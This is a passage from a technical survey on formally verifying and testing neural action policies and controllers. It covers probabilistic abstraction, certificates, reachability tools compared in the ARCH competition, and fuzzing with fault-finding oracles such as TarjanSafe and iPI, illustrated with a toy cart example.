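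Probabilities add little to the time needed to build the abstraction. Analyzing counterexamples is often the bottleneck and took more than half the time on six instances. On eight instances, the algorithm collected more than 10,000 paths for a single counterexample. Applicability filtering makes this worse because the counterexamples then tend to contain many unlikely paths, and 9 of the 13 runs with the filter reached a limit.

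Searching for the interval usually takes about as long as testing one given bound, and it sometimes proves a bound that the single test fails to prove. For the filtered four-block policy in the table, the incremental search proved a bound of 0.5 after 34 minutes, while the test of that bound alone ran out of time or memory.

To compare PPA with general probabilistic model checkers (Storm, PRISM, ePMC, Modest and PET), Vinzent and colleagues added the network to the model as a component. They had to round its values for three of the tools, which don't support real-valued variables. Only Storm solved an instance, a policy for six blocks, and it took 180 seconds, compared with 79 seconds for PPA.

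### Keeping the network outside the model

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that builds the Markov chain of a neural policy. Starting in the initial state, the tool runs the network to find its action, adds the possible successors of that action to the model, and repeats this for each new state. The model checker Storm then analyzes the chain. The network can have any size and architecture, because the tool only evaluates it on individual states.

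The number of reachable states limits this approach, as it does explicit enumeration in the worst-case setting. In one benchmark, an agent has to avoid two moving obstacles on a grid. On a 10 × 10 grid, the full model has about 1.08 million states and 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory. Fixing the policy left 1 million states but only 29 million transitions, which Storm could handle on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory. Building the chain took 52 minutes and checking it took less than 4. On a 12 × 12 grid, with 3 million states, the check failed.

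COOL-MC originally treated a policy that chooses at random as if it always took its most likely action. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) applied this shortcut to a simplified version of the game *Crazy Climber* and got a collision probability of 0. When they included every action the policy might take, weighted by its probability, they got 1. The correct model had five times as many states and took 22 minutes instead of 2.4.

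Researchers still use this explicit approach. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) analyzes Markov chains induced by policies, and *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies the approach to medical treatment. The second study removes one policy input at a time and recomputes the patients' survival probability to show how much the policy relies on that input.

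An explicit tool would probably run out of memory too on planning tasks with huge state spaces. But the comparison by Vinzent and colleagues does not test this, because their encoding also makes the model checkers handle the network's internal calculations. Storm's success on one instance suggests that at least some of these policies reach few enough states to list.

### Real-valued states: polyhedra and cells

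Explicit tools cannot list real-valued states. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) groups them into polyhedra, which are regions bounded by linear constraints. The environment in this work is deterministic, and all the randomness comes from the policy, which samples each action from a softmax over its outputs.

These probabilities differ between the states of a polyhedron, so each abstract transition has an interval of probabilities. Suppose the output for left lies between 0 and 1 and the output for right between 1 and 2. The probability of left is then at most 0.5, when both outputs are 1, and at least 1/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.12, when they are 0 and 2. The resulting model is an *interval Markov decision process*. Solving it with the worst value in every interval gives an upper bound on the failure probability. If the intervals are too wide,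 the method splits the polyhedra.

Bacci and Parker analyzed policies for a bouncing ball over 20 steps, for cruise control over 7 and for an inverted pendulum over 6. These were typically the longest horizons they could check within three hours. The bounds depended heavily on the shape of the regions. For the ball with the larger start region, they obtained a bound of 0.63 using rectangles, but using octagons they proved that the same policy cannot fail within 20 steps. In cruise control, the bound ranged from 0.03 to 0.62 depending on the settings. Since the method gives no lower bound, a high value may reflect a dangerous policy or a coarse abstraction.

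The aircraft study by Katz, Julian and colleagues divides a real-valued state space into rectangular cells. Each second, a network chooses one of nine instructions for the pilot, and the accelerations of both aircraft are random. For each cell, a network verifier finds every instruction the network might choose there. The analysis assumes the worst of these instructions and, for each random outcome, the worst cell the aircraft could enter. Value iteration then gives an upper bound on the probability of failure for every cell.

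Choosing the cells is much of the difficulty. In a simplified version with a fixed vertical speed for the other aircraft, 340,000 cells gave a useless bound of 1. Splitting cells whose possible successors had very different probabilities reduced the bound to 0.03, with 8.9 million cells. For the full model, the probability of a near collision is below 0.0605 from every state in which the aircraft are 40 seconds from losing horizontal separation. Computing this bound took about ten days on nine processor cores. The full model is deliberately pessimistic, because in it the pilot moves against most instructions 20 per cent of the time.

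Unlike PPA, this method analyzes the whole state space, including states that no execution reaches. But it gives a separate bound for each starting cell, whereas PPA's interval depends only on the worst start state.

### Certificates for random systems

An inductive invariant proves safety without following executions, and a *supermartingale certificate* does something similar for probabilities. It assigns every state a number that, on average, does not increase from one step to the next. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, use a certificate V with the following properties, where ρ is the required probability of success:

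- V is at least 0 everywhere and at most 1 in every start state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state.
- Outside the goal, V decreases on average by at least some fixed amount in every step, as long as it is below 1/(1 − ρ).

For ρ = 0.9, V would have to rise from 1 to 10 before an accident. A gambler who starts with one coin, cannot go into debt and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 10 per cent chance of ever holding ten coins. The same bound applies to V, so the probability of an accident is at most 0.1, even over unlimited time. Because V keeps decreasing on average, the system also reaches the goal with probability at least 0.9. This guarantee is stronger than the reach-avoid property used for planning policies.

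Without the goal requirement, V only has to be non-increasing on average. For the cart that can move back only from position 2, V can then be each state's failure probability divided by 0.19. This V is 1 in (3, 0), less than 1 in the other start states, and 1/0.19 in the unsafe states, which proves the bound of 0.19.

For real-valued systems, Badings and colleagues train a second network to represent the certificate. They check the conditions at grid points and use limits on how quickly the functions can change to cover the states in between. High values of ρ make this difficult because they require a steeper certificate, which needs a finer grid. For ρ = 0.999999, the certificate has to rise from 1 to 1,000,000. They therefore learn the logarithm of the certificate, which only has to rise from 0 to about 13.8. Using the logarithm and better limits on the networks' rate of change, they verified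 success probabilities as high as 99.9999 per cent.

The method assumes that a small change in the state causes only a small change in the policy's action. A policy that chooses between action labels violates this assumption because its action jumps at the decision boundary, for example from back to forward. Training changes the policy as well as the certificate, so the guarantee holds for the new policy but may not hold for the original.

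The approaches differ in what they assume:

| Work | States | Source of randomness | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinzent and colleagues | bounded integers | action outcomes, with an adversary | unlimited | upper and lower bounds |
| Gross and colleagues | discrete, few enough to list | action outcomes | finite or unlimited | probability for one initial state |
| Gross and Spieker | discrete, few enough to list | action outcomes and policy | finite or unlimited | probability for one initial state |
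| Bacci and Parker | real-valued | policy | 6 to 20 steps | upper bound |
| Katz, Julian and colleagues | real-valued | accelerations | 40 steps | upper bound |
| Badings and colleagues | real-valued | noise in the system | unlimited | upper bound, goal included |

### Where the probabilities come from

All these bounds depend on the probabilities in the model. A proven upper bound of 0.19 on the failure probability may be false if one outcome is slightly more likely than the model assumes. A worst-case proof needs only a complete list of outcomes, not their probabilities. According to the sepsis study, policies verified on its model may not transfer directly to real clinical settings.

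The adversary offers some protection when a probability is known only to lie within a range. For example, if a forward move sets the cart's flag with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, the model can include one forward operator for each of these two values. The worst case always lies at one end of the range, so the result also covers every value in between. For the cart that can move back only from position 2, the bound rises from 0.19 to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51.

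## Why do reachability tools for neural controllers not carry over?

Control engineers also verify neural networks that act in a loop with their surroundings. One of their tools proved in about half a minute that a model of a drone with twelve real-valued state variables settles at the right height. In 2022, Vinzent and colleagues considered comparing PPA with a tool of this type but decided against it because the tool would have been hard to adapt to their planning tasks.

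A *neural controller* is a network that outputs one or more real numbers, such as a force or a speed. This output u enters a differential equation

ẋ(t) = f(x(t), u(t)),

where x is the state of the system and ẋ is its rate of change. The controller usually reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its output constant until the next reading, an arrangement called *sample-and-hold*.

The cart becomes such a system if we leave out the load, let the position x be any real number, and use the difference between the network's two outputs as the speed: u = b − f, with b = ReLU(2 − x) and f = ReLU(x − 1). The controller reads the position once per second. Within one second, the cart moves to 3 − x if it starts between 1 and 2, and to 1 if it starts between 2 and 3. An execution that starts in 1 ≤ x ≤ 3 therefore never reaches the unsafe region x ≤ 0.

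The same network can be safe in one model and unsafe in another, depending on the interval between readings. If the controller holds its output for two seconds, a cart at x = 2 keeps moving at velocity −1 and reaches 0. If the controller adjusts the velocity continuously, the cart slows down and settles at 1.5.

### Carrying a set of states through the loop

A reachability tool begins with the set of all start states. For each control period, it computes a set containing every possible controller output, then a set containing every state the system can reach before the next reading. If none of the state sets overlaps the unsafe region, the system is safe for the time covered.

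The accuracy of the result depends on how the tool represents sets. With plain intervals, 1 ≤ x ≤ 3 gives 0 ≤ b ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ f ≤ 2, so u lies between −2 and 1 and the next position between −1 and 4. The lower bound of −1 is a false alarm because it combines the position x = 1 with the speed −2, which the controller outputs only at x = 3.

*Zonotopes* preserve the connection between position and speed by writing both in the same unknowns. Let x = 2 + α, where α lies between −1 and 1. The forward neuron is active, so f = 1 + α. The back neuron may be active or inactive, so the tool encloses its output in a band, b = 0.25 − 0.5α + 0.25β, where β is a new unknown between −1 and 1. The next position is then x + b − f = 1.25 − 0.5α + 0.25β, which lies between 0.5 and 2, so the false alarm disappears.

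*Star sets* also store linear constraints on the unknowns. Here they can record that b ≥ 0, b ≥ 2 − x and b ≤ (3 − x)/2. These constraints limit the next position, 1 + b, to its exact range, between 1 and 2. The tool NNV uses star sets. As Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) explain in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, NNV can work with such approximations or compute a network's output set exactly. Exact computation splits a set wherever a neuron may be active or inactive, so the number of sets can grow quickly.

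The cart's motion can be calculated exactly, but most differential equations have no exact solution formula. *Taylor models* approximate the solution by a polynomial and add an interval that covers the error. For example, if friction slows an object with initial speed v₀ according to v̇ = −v, its speed during the first 0.1 seconds is v₀(1 − t + t²/2), with an error of at most 0.0002·v₀. Since the polynomial contains v₀, it preserves how the speed at the end of the period depends on the initial speed.

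Most current tools combine several of these techniques. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the dynamics. CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models with the bound propagation of α,β-CROWN. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can describe curved sets because they allow products of unknowns. POLAR uses polynomial arithmetic. Verisig treats the network as part of the dynamical system, and a later version approximates the neurons with Taylor models. According to Vinzent and colleagues, that version handles smooth activation functions, so it would need a smooth approximation of ReLU.

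### How far the tools get

The ARCH workshop compares such tools every year in a friendly competition that does not rank them. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers the latest round, in which four tools took part: CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax. NNV last took part in 2025, on the same hardware and benchmarks. POLAR and Verisig entered in neither year, so the reports for those years do not compare them with the others.

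The table gives times in seconds for some of the benchmarks. A dash means that the tool did not prove the property.

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers | Horizon | Decisions | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | NNV (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 27 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 10 s | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | – |
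| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 3 s | 30 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 | – |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | – | – |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | 30 | 412 | 135 | – | – |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | 30 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 | 405 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s | 40 | – | – | – | – |

The networks are about as small as the planning policies that PPA can handle, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The number of decisions is much larger than in the bounded model checking experiments. However, the start sets are often narrow. In the unicycle benchmark, each variable starts within a range of at most 0.05.

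Wider start sets usually have to be split. CROWN-Reach split the quadrotor's start set into 1,024 pieces, and in 2025 NNV split the start set of a simple pendulum, which has only two state variables, into 1,400. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only with a start set 100 times narrower in each of six variables.

Frequent decisions also cause difficulty. In the CartPole benchmark, a controller makes 500 decisions in ten seconds to balance a pole, and CORA proved the property only after every start range was shrunk to 40 per cent of its size. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures on spacecraft docking to that problem's non-linear safety condition. The failures may also have another cause, because CORA's computed sets grew out of control while the simulated runs looked stable.

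The way a network is trained can greatly affect how long it takes to verify. The two navigation networks have the same structure, but CORA verified the one trained on whole sets of states about 180 times faster than the one trained on single states. This training method isn't specific to control, so it might also make action policies easier to verify.

The results for immrax are hard to compare with the rest because it assumes that the controller reacts continuously. On the simple pendulum, it found a violation, whereas the other three tools proved the sample-and-hold version correct. For attitude control, the 2026 report's table lists a violation found by immrax, but its text describes a successful proof.

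### A label instead of a number

The original cart's network picks a label. Suppose y = 0 and 1 ≤ x ≤ 3, ignoring failed moves. As with unrolling, a tool that works only with intervals has to apply both labels to the whole interval. This gives [0, 3] after one step and a false alarm at position 0.

The tool can avoid this by splitting the interval at 1.5, where the decision changes:

- For 1 ≤ x ≤ 1.5 the policy picks back, and the cart moves to [2, 2.5].
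- For 1.5 ≤ x ≤ 3 it picks forward, and the cart moves to [0.5, 2].

Neither set contains an unsafe position. But [0.5, 2] lies on both sides of 1.5, so the tool has to split it again before the next step, which leaves three sets after two steps. In the worst case every set needs splitting at every step, so the number of sets doubles each time and can exceed a million after 20 steps. Policies with more labels can produce even more.

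A tool could limit this growth by merging sets. This works well for the cart because the smallest interval that contains both [2, 2.5] and [0.5, 2] is [0.5, 2.5], and from there the policy always leads back into the same interval. In other tasks, the merged set may include unsafe states that lie between two safe sets, which would bring back the false alarm. PPA has at most 2^m abstract states for m predicates and expands each at most once.

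One could also treat the label as a number and enclose its effect in a band, as a zonotope does for a ReLU. The cart's position changes by +1 or −1, which always lies within 1 of the line 1.5 − x. This bounds the next position between 0.5 and 2.5 without any splitting. However, the band around a ReLU narrows as the set of inputs shrinks, while the band around a jump has to cover the whole jump. If one label moves a block and another moves a truck, the band also contains states in which each has moved part of the way.

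### Integers, outcomes, start conditions and time

The cart can occupy only two positions in the set [0.5, 2], which are 1 and 2. The other points in the set may cause false alarms, as in a continuous relaxation. If a set is given by one range per variable, the tool can round the limits inward, which here gives [1, 2]. Tightening a set this way is much harder when its constraints link several variables.

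Uncertainty also takes a different form. A neural controller may have to cope with a *bounded disturbance*, a small error that may take any value in some range. Among the competition's twelve benchmarks, only the unicycle has one, an error of up to 0.0001 that affects the acceleration. A zonotope needs only one more unknown to represent this, and the result is still a single set. (JuliaReach simplifies further by assuming that the error stays constant during a run.)

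In planning, the possible outcomes of an action can be far apart. One can still describe a failed cart move as a disturbance, x′ = x − 1 + w with 0 ≤ w ≤ 1, because its two outcomes are adjacent. But suppose a block may land on another block or fall on the table, and the model numbers these places 2 and 7. A range from 2 to 7 would include four places where the block cannot be, so the tool has to keep a separate set for each outcome, which adds to the growth caused by the labels. Probabilities are another obstacle. Vinzent and colleagues list several methods for verifying neural controllers and note that none can account for probabilistic behaviour.

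The start sets in the competition are mostly boxes, with one range for each variable, but a start condition in planning can be any Boolean combination of linear constraints. Suppose eight variables store the positions of eight tiles, and no two tiles may share a position. Each order of the eight values forms a separate region, so a tool that works with convex sets would need 8! = 40,320 sets. An SMT solver can take the whole condition as a formula, although it may still have to consider many cases.

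Finally, the competition's properties cover between 0.4 and 40 seconds, while a safe action policy has to stay safe for unlimited time. A reachability tool can sometimes prove this. In the zonotope calculation for the cart with real-valued speed, the position is between 0.5 and 2 after one second and between 1 and about 2.33 after two. The second range lies inside the start set, so the same argument applies again and the cart is safe forever. This works only if approximation errors do not make the sets grow. Marzari and colleagues describe one reachability method for neural feedback loops that becomes more conservative as the horizon increases.

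Several of the control benchmarks also require the system to reach a target by a deadline, whereas a planning policy that stalls still counts as safe.

### Aircraft controllers that pick labels

Some neural controllers choose from a set of actions instead of outputting a number to be used directly. VerticalCAS, one of the competition's benchmarks, warns a pilot about an approaching aircraft. Once per second, it chooses one of nine instructions, such as "do not climb" or "descend". It has nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons, and the previous instruction determines which network runs next. It picks the instruction with the highest score, exactly as an action policy picks its action.

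The pilot's response adds non-determinism because most instructions allow a choice of three accelerations. The property to verify is that the two aircraft do not come within 100 feet of each other's altitude at any of the next ten steps, whichever accelerations are chosen. The start set spans only four feet of relative altitude, combined with one of four climb rates.

This is close to the problem that PPA solves, except that the state is real-valued, and the tools did not support it well. CORA and JuliaReach had no built-in way to handle several controllers and discrete time, so their developers wrote special algorithms. CROWN-Reach checks at every step that all states in the current set receive the same instruction. This check would fail at the first step on the cart's interval [1, 3].

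The tools also replaced the pilot's choice of acceleration with a fixed rule. The pilot always uses the middle acceleration under the "middle" rule, and the one that brings the aircraft closer together under the "worst" rule.

| Initial climb rate (feet per second) | Middle rule | Worst rule |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | safe | safe |
| −22.5 | safe | unsafe |
| −25.5 | unsafe | unsafe |
| −28.5 | unsafe | unsafe |

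CORA, CROWN-Reach and, in 2025, NNV agree on all eight results, and JuliaReach confirms the four results for the middle rule. The pilot is free to follow either rule, so an accident under either one refutes the original property. It is therefore false for three of the four climb rates.

The results do not prove the claim for −19.5. The acceleration that brings the aircraft closer now may also trigger a stronger instruction one second later, so another choice could turn out worse. Ten steps allow up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of accelerations. JuliaReach needed about 0.02 seconds for one sequence, so checking all of them would take about 20 minutes if the others take as long. With 20 steps, there could be more than three billion sequences.

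ACAS Xu, whose networks were the test case for Reluplex, raises the same issues when one verifies whole encounters instead of single decisions. It also chooses among a few instructions and uses the previous one to select the next network. Its instructions turn the aircraft, so the dynamics contain sines and cosines, which VerticalCAS avoids. In their probabilistic aircraft study, Katz, Julian and colleagues limited the growth in the number of sets by dividing the state space into fixed cells, much as PPA uses fixed abstract states.

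### Unlimited-time proofs for controllers

Abstraction also works for controllers with real-valued outputs. Suppose one abstract state contains all positions of the real-valued cart with 1 ≤ x ≤ 3. The solver must decide whether any of them leads to a position below 1. The query consists of 1 ≤ x ≤ 3, the network's equations, x′ = x + b − f, and x′ < 1. It has no solution, because x′ = 1 + b and b is never negative. A similar query rules out positions above 3. The cart moves at constant speed between readings, so it stays between 1 and 3 at all times.

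Sun, Khedr and Shoukry used this general approach in 2019, three years before PPA. Vinzent and colleagues describe the 2019 method as computing an abstraction with an SMT solver and performing reachability analysis on it. The method applies to systems with linear dynamics and is specific to one autonomous-car setting. The two fields are therefore less separate than their different tools make them seem.

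A *barrier certificate* replaces the abstract states with a function B of the state. In a deterministic system with continuous feedback, B can have the following properties:

- B is at most 0 in every start state.
- B is above 0 in every unsafe state.
- Wherever B equals 0, it decreases as the system moves.

An execution starts where B ≤ 0 and cannot cross the boundary, so it never reaches an unsafe state. For the cart with continuous feedback, B(x) = (x − 2)² − 1 has these properties. It is at most 0 exactly when 1 ≤ x ≤ 3, and it equals 3 at x = 0. To show that the cart cannot leave this interval, it is enough to check the two ends. The speed is 1 at x = 1 and −2 at x = 3, so the cart moves inward and B decreases at both ends.

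Under sample-and-hold, checking the ends is not enough. When the controller holds its output for two seconds, the speeds at x = 1 and x = 3 are unchanged, but the cart still rolls from 2 to 0. The third condition must therefore require that if B ≤ 0 at one reading, B stays at or below 0 until the next reading.

Marzari and colleagues note that such a certificate gives strong guarantees when engineers can derive it by hand. It can also correct or reject unsafe actions while the system runs. The method could also be used in planning, by checking the period condition for every label and outcome. But a smooth function suits variables such as distance and speed better than a number that represents a block's position. A Boolean combination of predicates, which PPA produces, is a more natural choice there.

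*Differential dynamic logic* can also be used to prove safety for unlimited time. It is a logic for programs that combine decisions with differential equations, and it can express that a property holds after any number of control periods. One first proves that a whole range of decisions is safe, without considering a particular network. In the cart example, if 1 ≤ x ≤ 3 and the controller chooses any speed u with 1 ≤ x + u ≤ 3, then the cart stays between 1 and 3 for the next second. The same argument applies to every following second, so the cart stays there forever.

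A network verifier only has to show that the network always chooses such a speed. The network does so here, because x + u = 1 + b lies between 1 and 2. The query covers one decision and contains one copy of the network. Retraining the network requires repeating only this query, because the rest of the proof does not involve the network.

The structure is the same as in the two-query proof for the original cart, so someone still has to find a suitable region and a suitable range of decisions. Constraints in realistic systems are often non-linear. For example, a car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed, so a verifier that accepts only linear constraints would need an approximation.

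### What each side would need

The table lists the main changes that each kind of tool would need.

| | Reachability tool for an action policy | PPA for a neural controller |
|---|---|---|
| Network output | split sets where the label changes | insert the outputs into the update |
| State | remove non-integer states | omit the integer tests |
| Uncertainty | keep a set for each outcome | add a variable for the disturbance |
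| Start condition | divide it into convex sets | no change |
| Dynamics | no change for linear updates | enclose the solutions of differential equations |
| Time | detect when sets return to an earlier region | cover the time between decisions |

Extending PPA looks easier if the dynamics are linear and time is discrete. The queries would become simpler, since the solver would not have to compare the scores of different labels or look for integer solutions, but refinement might never finish because there are infinitely many states. For non-linear dynamics, a Taylor model could supply linear bounds on the successors of each abstract state. These bounds would be loose for large abstract states, so the method would need predicates that keep the states small.

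A reachability tool with all the additions in the table would resemble the symbolic search that Schubert and Höller use for tree ensembles, with star sets in place of decision diagrams. It would have the advantage of needing no predicates. Whether it would be faster than PPA depends on how often its sets cross a decision boundary, which nobody can tell from the control benchmarks.

The published times don't settle this either. Vinzent and colleagues compared PPA with enumeration, bounded model checking and general model checkers, but not with reachability tools, and PPA was not entered in the 2025 or 2026 competition. The reported times, seconds for a pendulum and hours for stacking blocks, are for different problems and can't be compared directly.

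VerticalCAS could serve as a shared benchmark. All its accelerations are multiples of g/24, where g is gravitational acceleration. For any given starting altitude and climb rate, every later altitude therefore lies on a regular grid, which PPA's integer variables could represent exactly. Only the four-foot range of starting altitudes would need real numbers or an approximation.

The two fields would also need a common way to write such problems down. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), presents separate specification languages for discrete states and for real-valued signals. Vinzent and colleagues write their tasks in JANI, a language for networks of automata. The control competition distributes its dynamics as program code and its properties as plain text. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that a standard format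 would make it easier for new tools to enter.

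## What can testing show when a proof is out of reach?

When a network or task is too large for any verifier, one can still run the policy and watch for accidents. A run that ends in a state satisfying the unsafety condition proves that the policy is unsafe, but doesn't show that the policy is at fault, because the run may have started in a state from which no policy can rule out an accident.

### Bugs and faults

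Steinmetz and colleagues argued in *Debugging a Policy* (2022) that a failure counts against a policy only if another policy would have done better. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, apply this idea to safety:

- A state is *safe* if at least one policy avoids all forbidden states from it, whatever the outcomes of its actions. Otherwise the state is *lost*. (The paper calls lost states "unsafe", the same word it uses for forbidden ones.)
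- A state is a *bug* if it is safe but the tested policy can fail from it.
- A *fault* is a decision that can lead from a safe state to a lost one.

A car that drives too fast towards a wall can no longer avoid the crash some time before it hits the wall. Every earlier state from which it could still have avoided the crash is a bug, even if the policy's decision there was harmless, while the fault is the decision to accelerate.

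### Four states

Consider again the cart that can move back only from position 2, with applicability filtering and without a load. It has four states, x = 0 to x = 3, and x = 0 is forbidden. To find the lost states, give each forbidden state the value 1 and all others 0, then repeatedly apply the rule

V(s) = min over applicable labels l of (max over successors s′ of l in s of V(s′))

to the states that are not forbidden. The maximum again represents an opponent who picks the outcome. The minimum is new compared with the rule for a fixed policy, and represents the freedom to choose a better label.

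| x | Labels and possible successors | Initial value | Value after one round | Label the policy picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | forbidden | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1 | forward: 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 | forward |
| 2 | forward: 1 or 2; back: 3 | 0 | 0 | forward |
| 3 | forward: 2 or 3 | 0 | 0 | forward |

A second round changes nothing, so positions 0 and 1 are lost and positions 2 and 3 are safe. The repaired tree ensemble for this cart is one policy that avoids failure from positions 2 and 3.

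Suppose a test produces the run 3, 2, 1, 0. The policy's only fault is choosing forward in position 2. It had no alternative in position 1, so a failing run that starts there is no evidence against the policy.

Whether a state is safe depends only on the task, not on the network, so calculating this involves no ReLU neurons. That is a large part of why the calculation can be much faster than verifying the policy.

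### Fuzzing: looking for failing runs

Random runs of a reasonably good policy seldom fail, so Jain and colleagues use *fuzzing*, which here means generating runs with a bias towards failure. Their fuzzer draws a start state at random and follows the policy, but it selects the outcome of each action, favouring those that seem closest to a forbidden state. The failures it finds could also happen in an ordinary run, because it selects only from outcomes the actions can have.

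The fuzzer measures closeness by how far each linear constraint in the unsafety condition is from holding. It adds these distances for constraints joined by "and" and takes the smallest for constraints joined by "or". For the cart, the distance to x ≤ 0 is x, so a greedy fuzzer picks the successful outcome of every forward move and gets from position 3 to 0 in three steps. Another version picks each outcome with probability proportional to e^(−h), where h is the outcome's distance. In position 3, it picks the successful move with probability 0.73. If several outcomes are equally close, the fuzzer can search further ahead.

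The benchmarks included Blocksworld, the sliding-tile puzzle, Beluga, four control tasks such as balancing a pole, and a task in which a truck must not drive past the end of a line. The new policies had hidden layers of 16 to 256 neurons, and Jain and colleagues kept the best-performing unsafe policy for each task. They ran each version of the fuzzer 1,000 times per task.

The bias produced many more failing runs than uniform sampling, especially when the fuzzer could look ahead without limit. That version also took by far the longest. The bias made no difference on the control tasks, where each action has only one outcome. No version found a failing run in Blocksworld, so those policies may be safe or may fail only rarely.

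### TarjanSafe: searching for a safe alternative

A *test oracle* is a procedure that decides whether a test has revealed an error. For a failing run, it has to decide whether the states on the run are safe. Computing the values of all states, as in the table, nearly always exceeded the 12 gigabytes of memory that Jain and colleagues allowed. Their algorithm TarjanSafe instead explores only the states it needs. Starting in position 2 of the cart, it proceeds as follows:

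1. It tries forward, which may lead to position 1. The only label there may lead to 0, so it marks position 1 as lost and rejects forward.
2. It tries back, which leads to position 3. From there, forward leads to 2 or 3, both of which it is still examining.
3. It has found a cycle that contains no lost state, so position 2 is safe.

TarjanSafe is named after Tarjan's algorithm, a standard method for finding groups of states that can all reach one another. It uses the algorithm to detect when it has finished examining such a group.

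The search is often quick because a safe policy may need only a short cycle. TarjanSafe decided almost all test states in a fraction of a second.

TarjanSafe can also be extremely slow. Until it finishes exploring a cycle, it cannot record the cycle's states as safe, since they may depend on a state that later turns out to be lost. If it reaches one of them again by another route, it repeats the work. Schmalz and Jain construct a task with d layers of two states each, in which every action may lead to either state of the next layer and the last layer leads back to the start. No state is forbidden, but TarjanSafe still follows every route through the layers. With 30 layers, the task has 62 states and more than a billion routes.

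### iPI: the same best case without the exponential worst case

One way to avoid this repetition is to work backwards from the forbidden states and mark a state as lost once each of its actions can lead to a lost state. This takes time proportional to the number of transitions. But the benchmarks have so many forbidden states that the method ran out of memory before its first backward step. Storing the lost states in binary decision diagrams also failed, because the diagrams became too large after a few steps.

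Schmalz and Jain therefore developed *iPI*, short for improved policy iteration. It searches forwards like TarjanSafe, but visits each state at most once per pass:

- If an action leads back to a state already visited in this pass, iPI provisionally accepts that state.
- If every action in a state can lead to a lost state, iPI marks the state as lost and keeps the mark for later passes.
- If a pass has marked new states, iPI starts another pass, unless the start state itself is lost.

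Another pass is necessary because iPI may have accepted a state that leads to one it marked as lost only later. Each repetition follows the discovery of at least one more lost state, so the number of passes cannot grow faster than the number of states. (Taken literally, the published pseudocode also repeats when it meets a state marked in an earlier pass. It would then never finish on the cart, where each pass tries forward first and meets position 1 again.)

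| Algorithm | Best case, if a safe policy exists | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| TarjanSafe | states reachable under the smallest safe policy | exponential in the number of states |
| Backward marking | number of forbidden states | number of transitions |
| iPI | states reachable under the smallest safe policy | number of transitions times number of states |

On larger versions of the earlier benchmarks, with up to 80 integer variables, iPI and TarjanSafe were about equally fast, and iPI solved almost every problem within a second. They differed on Flappy Bird, where a bird has to avoid obstacles and returns to the left edge whenever it reaches the right one. Each move up or down may also carry the bird forward, so many routes lead to the same position. iPI's advantage grew exponentially for safe states, but the two algorithms performed alike for lost states. Schmalz and Jain designed the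 task to expose TarjanSafe's weakness, so the results don't show how often the problem arises in practice.

In tests, iPI gained no advantage from trying the learned policy's preferred action first, and sorting the actions took extra time.

### Finding the decision that caused the failure

Fault analysis applies the oracle to the states of a failing run, working backward from the end and reusing earlier results. On the cart's run, it finds that position 1 is lost and position 2 is safe, which identifies the fault. The same analysis works on failing runs found by bounded model checking or the refinement loop.

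TarjanSafe found at least one fault in 86 per cent of the failing runs. A failing run that visits a safe state must contain a fault, because it has to move from there to a lost state before it fails. So in the other 14 per cent, either every state in the run was lost or the analysis was incomplete. Most runs had only one fault.

Jain and colleagues also tried letting the alternative policy differ from the tested one in at most r decisions on any run. A bug that one changed decision can remove may be easier to fix than one that requires many. But the limit can be misleading when a policy runs in a cycle. For the cart, the safe policy differs from the tested one only in position 2, but it keeps returning there and every visit counts as another difference, so no finite r is large enough.

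In the experiments, the limited searches confirmed far fewer bugs and were no faster at confirming them. They were usually faster at showing that no safe alternative exists within the limit, but this does not prove that a state is lost.

An exact oracle is practical here because it only has to avoid failure, not reach the goal. To test whether a policy reaches the goal optimally, an exact oracle would have to solve the problem the policy was trained for. In *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*, Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann (2026) instead compare the policy with others produced during its training. A state is a bug if any of them does better from it, but the test is inconclusive if none does.

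### What a statistical bound means

*Deep statistical model checking* runs a policy many times with random outcomes to estimate how often it fails, which neither fuzzing nor fault analysis shows. *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) describes the approach, which treats the network as a black box that picks the actions in a probabilistic model. The original tools need a formal model, but *PyDSMC* (Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues) presents a newer tool that works with any simulator that uses Gymnasium, a common programming interface for reinforcement learning.

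The result is a *confidence interval*. At a 95 per cent confidence level, a sound method produces intervals that contain the true value at least 95 per cent of the time, though any particular interval may not contain it.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of runs that is always sufficient. For a quantity between a and b, a maximum error of ε and a confidence level of 1 − κ, it is

k ≥ (b − a)² · ln(2/κ) / (2ε²).

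A failure probability lies between 0 and 1, so b − a = 1. At 95 per cent confidence, an error of at most 0.05 requires 738 runs, 0.01 requires 18,445, and 0.001 requires about 1.84 million. Reducing the error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many runs.

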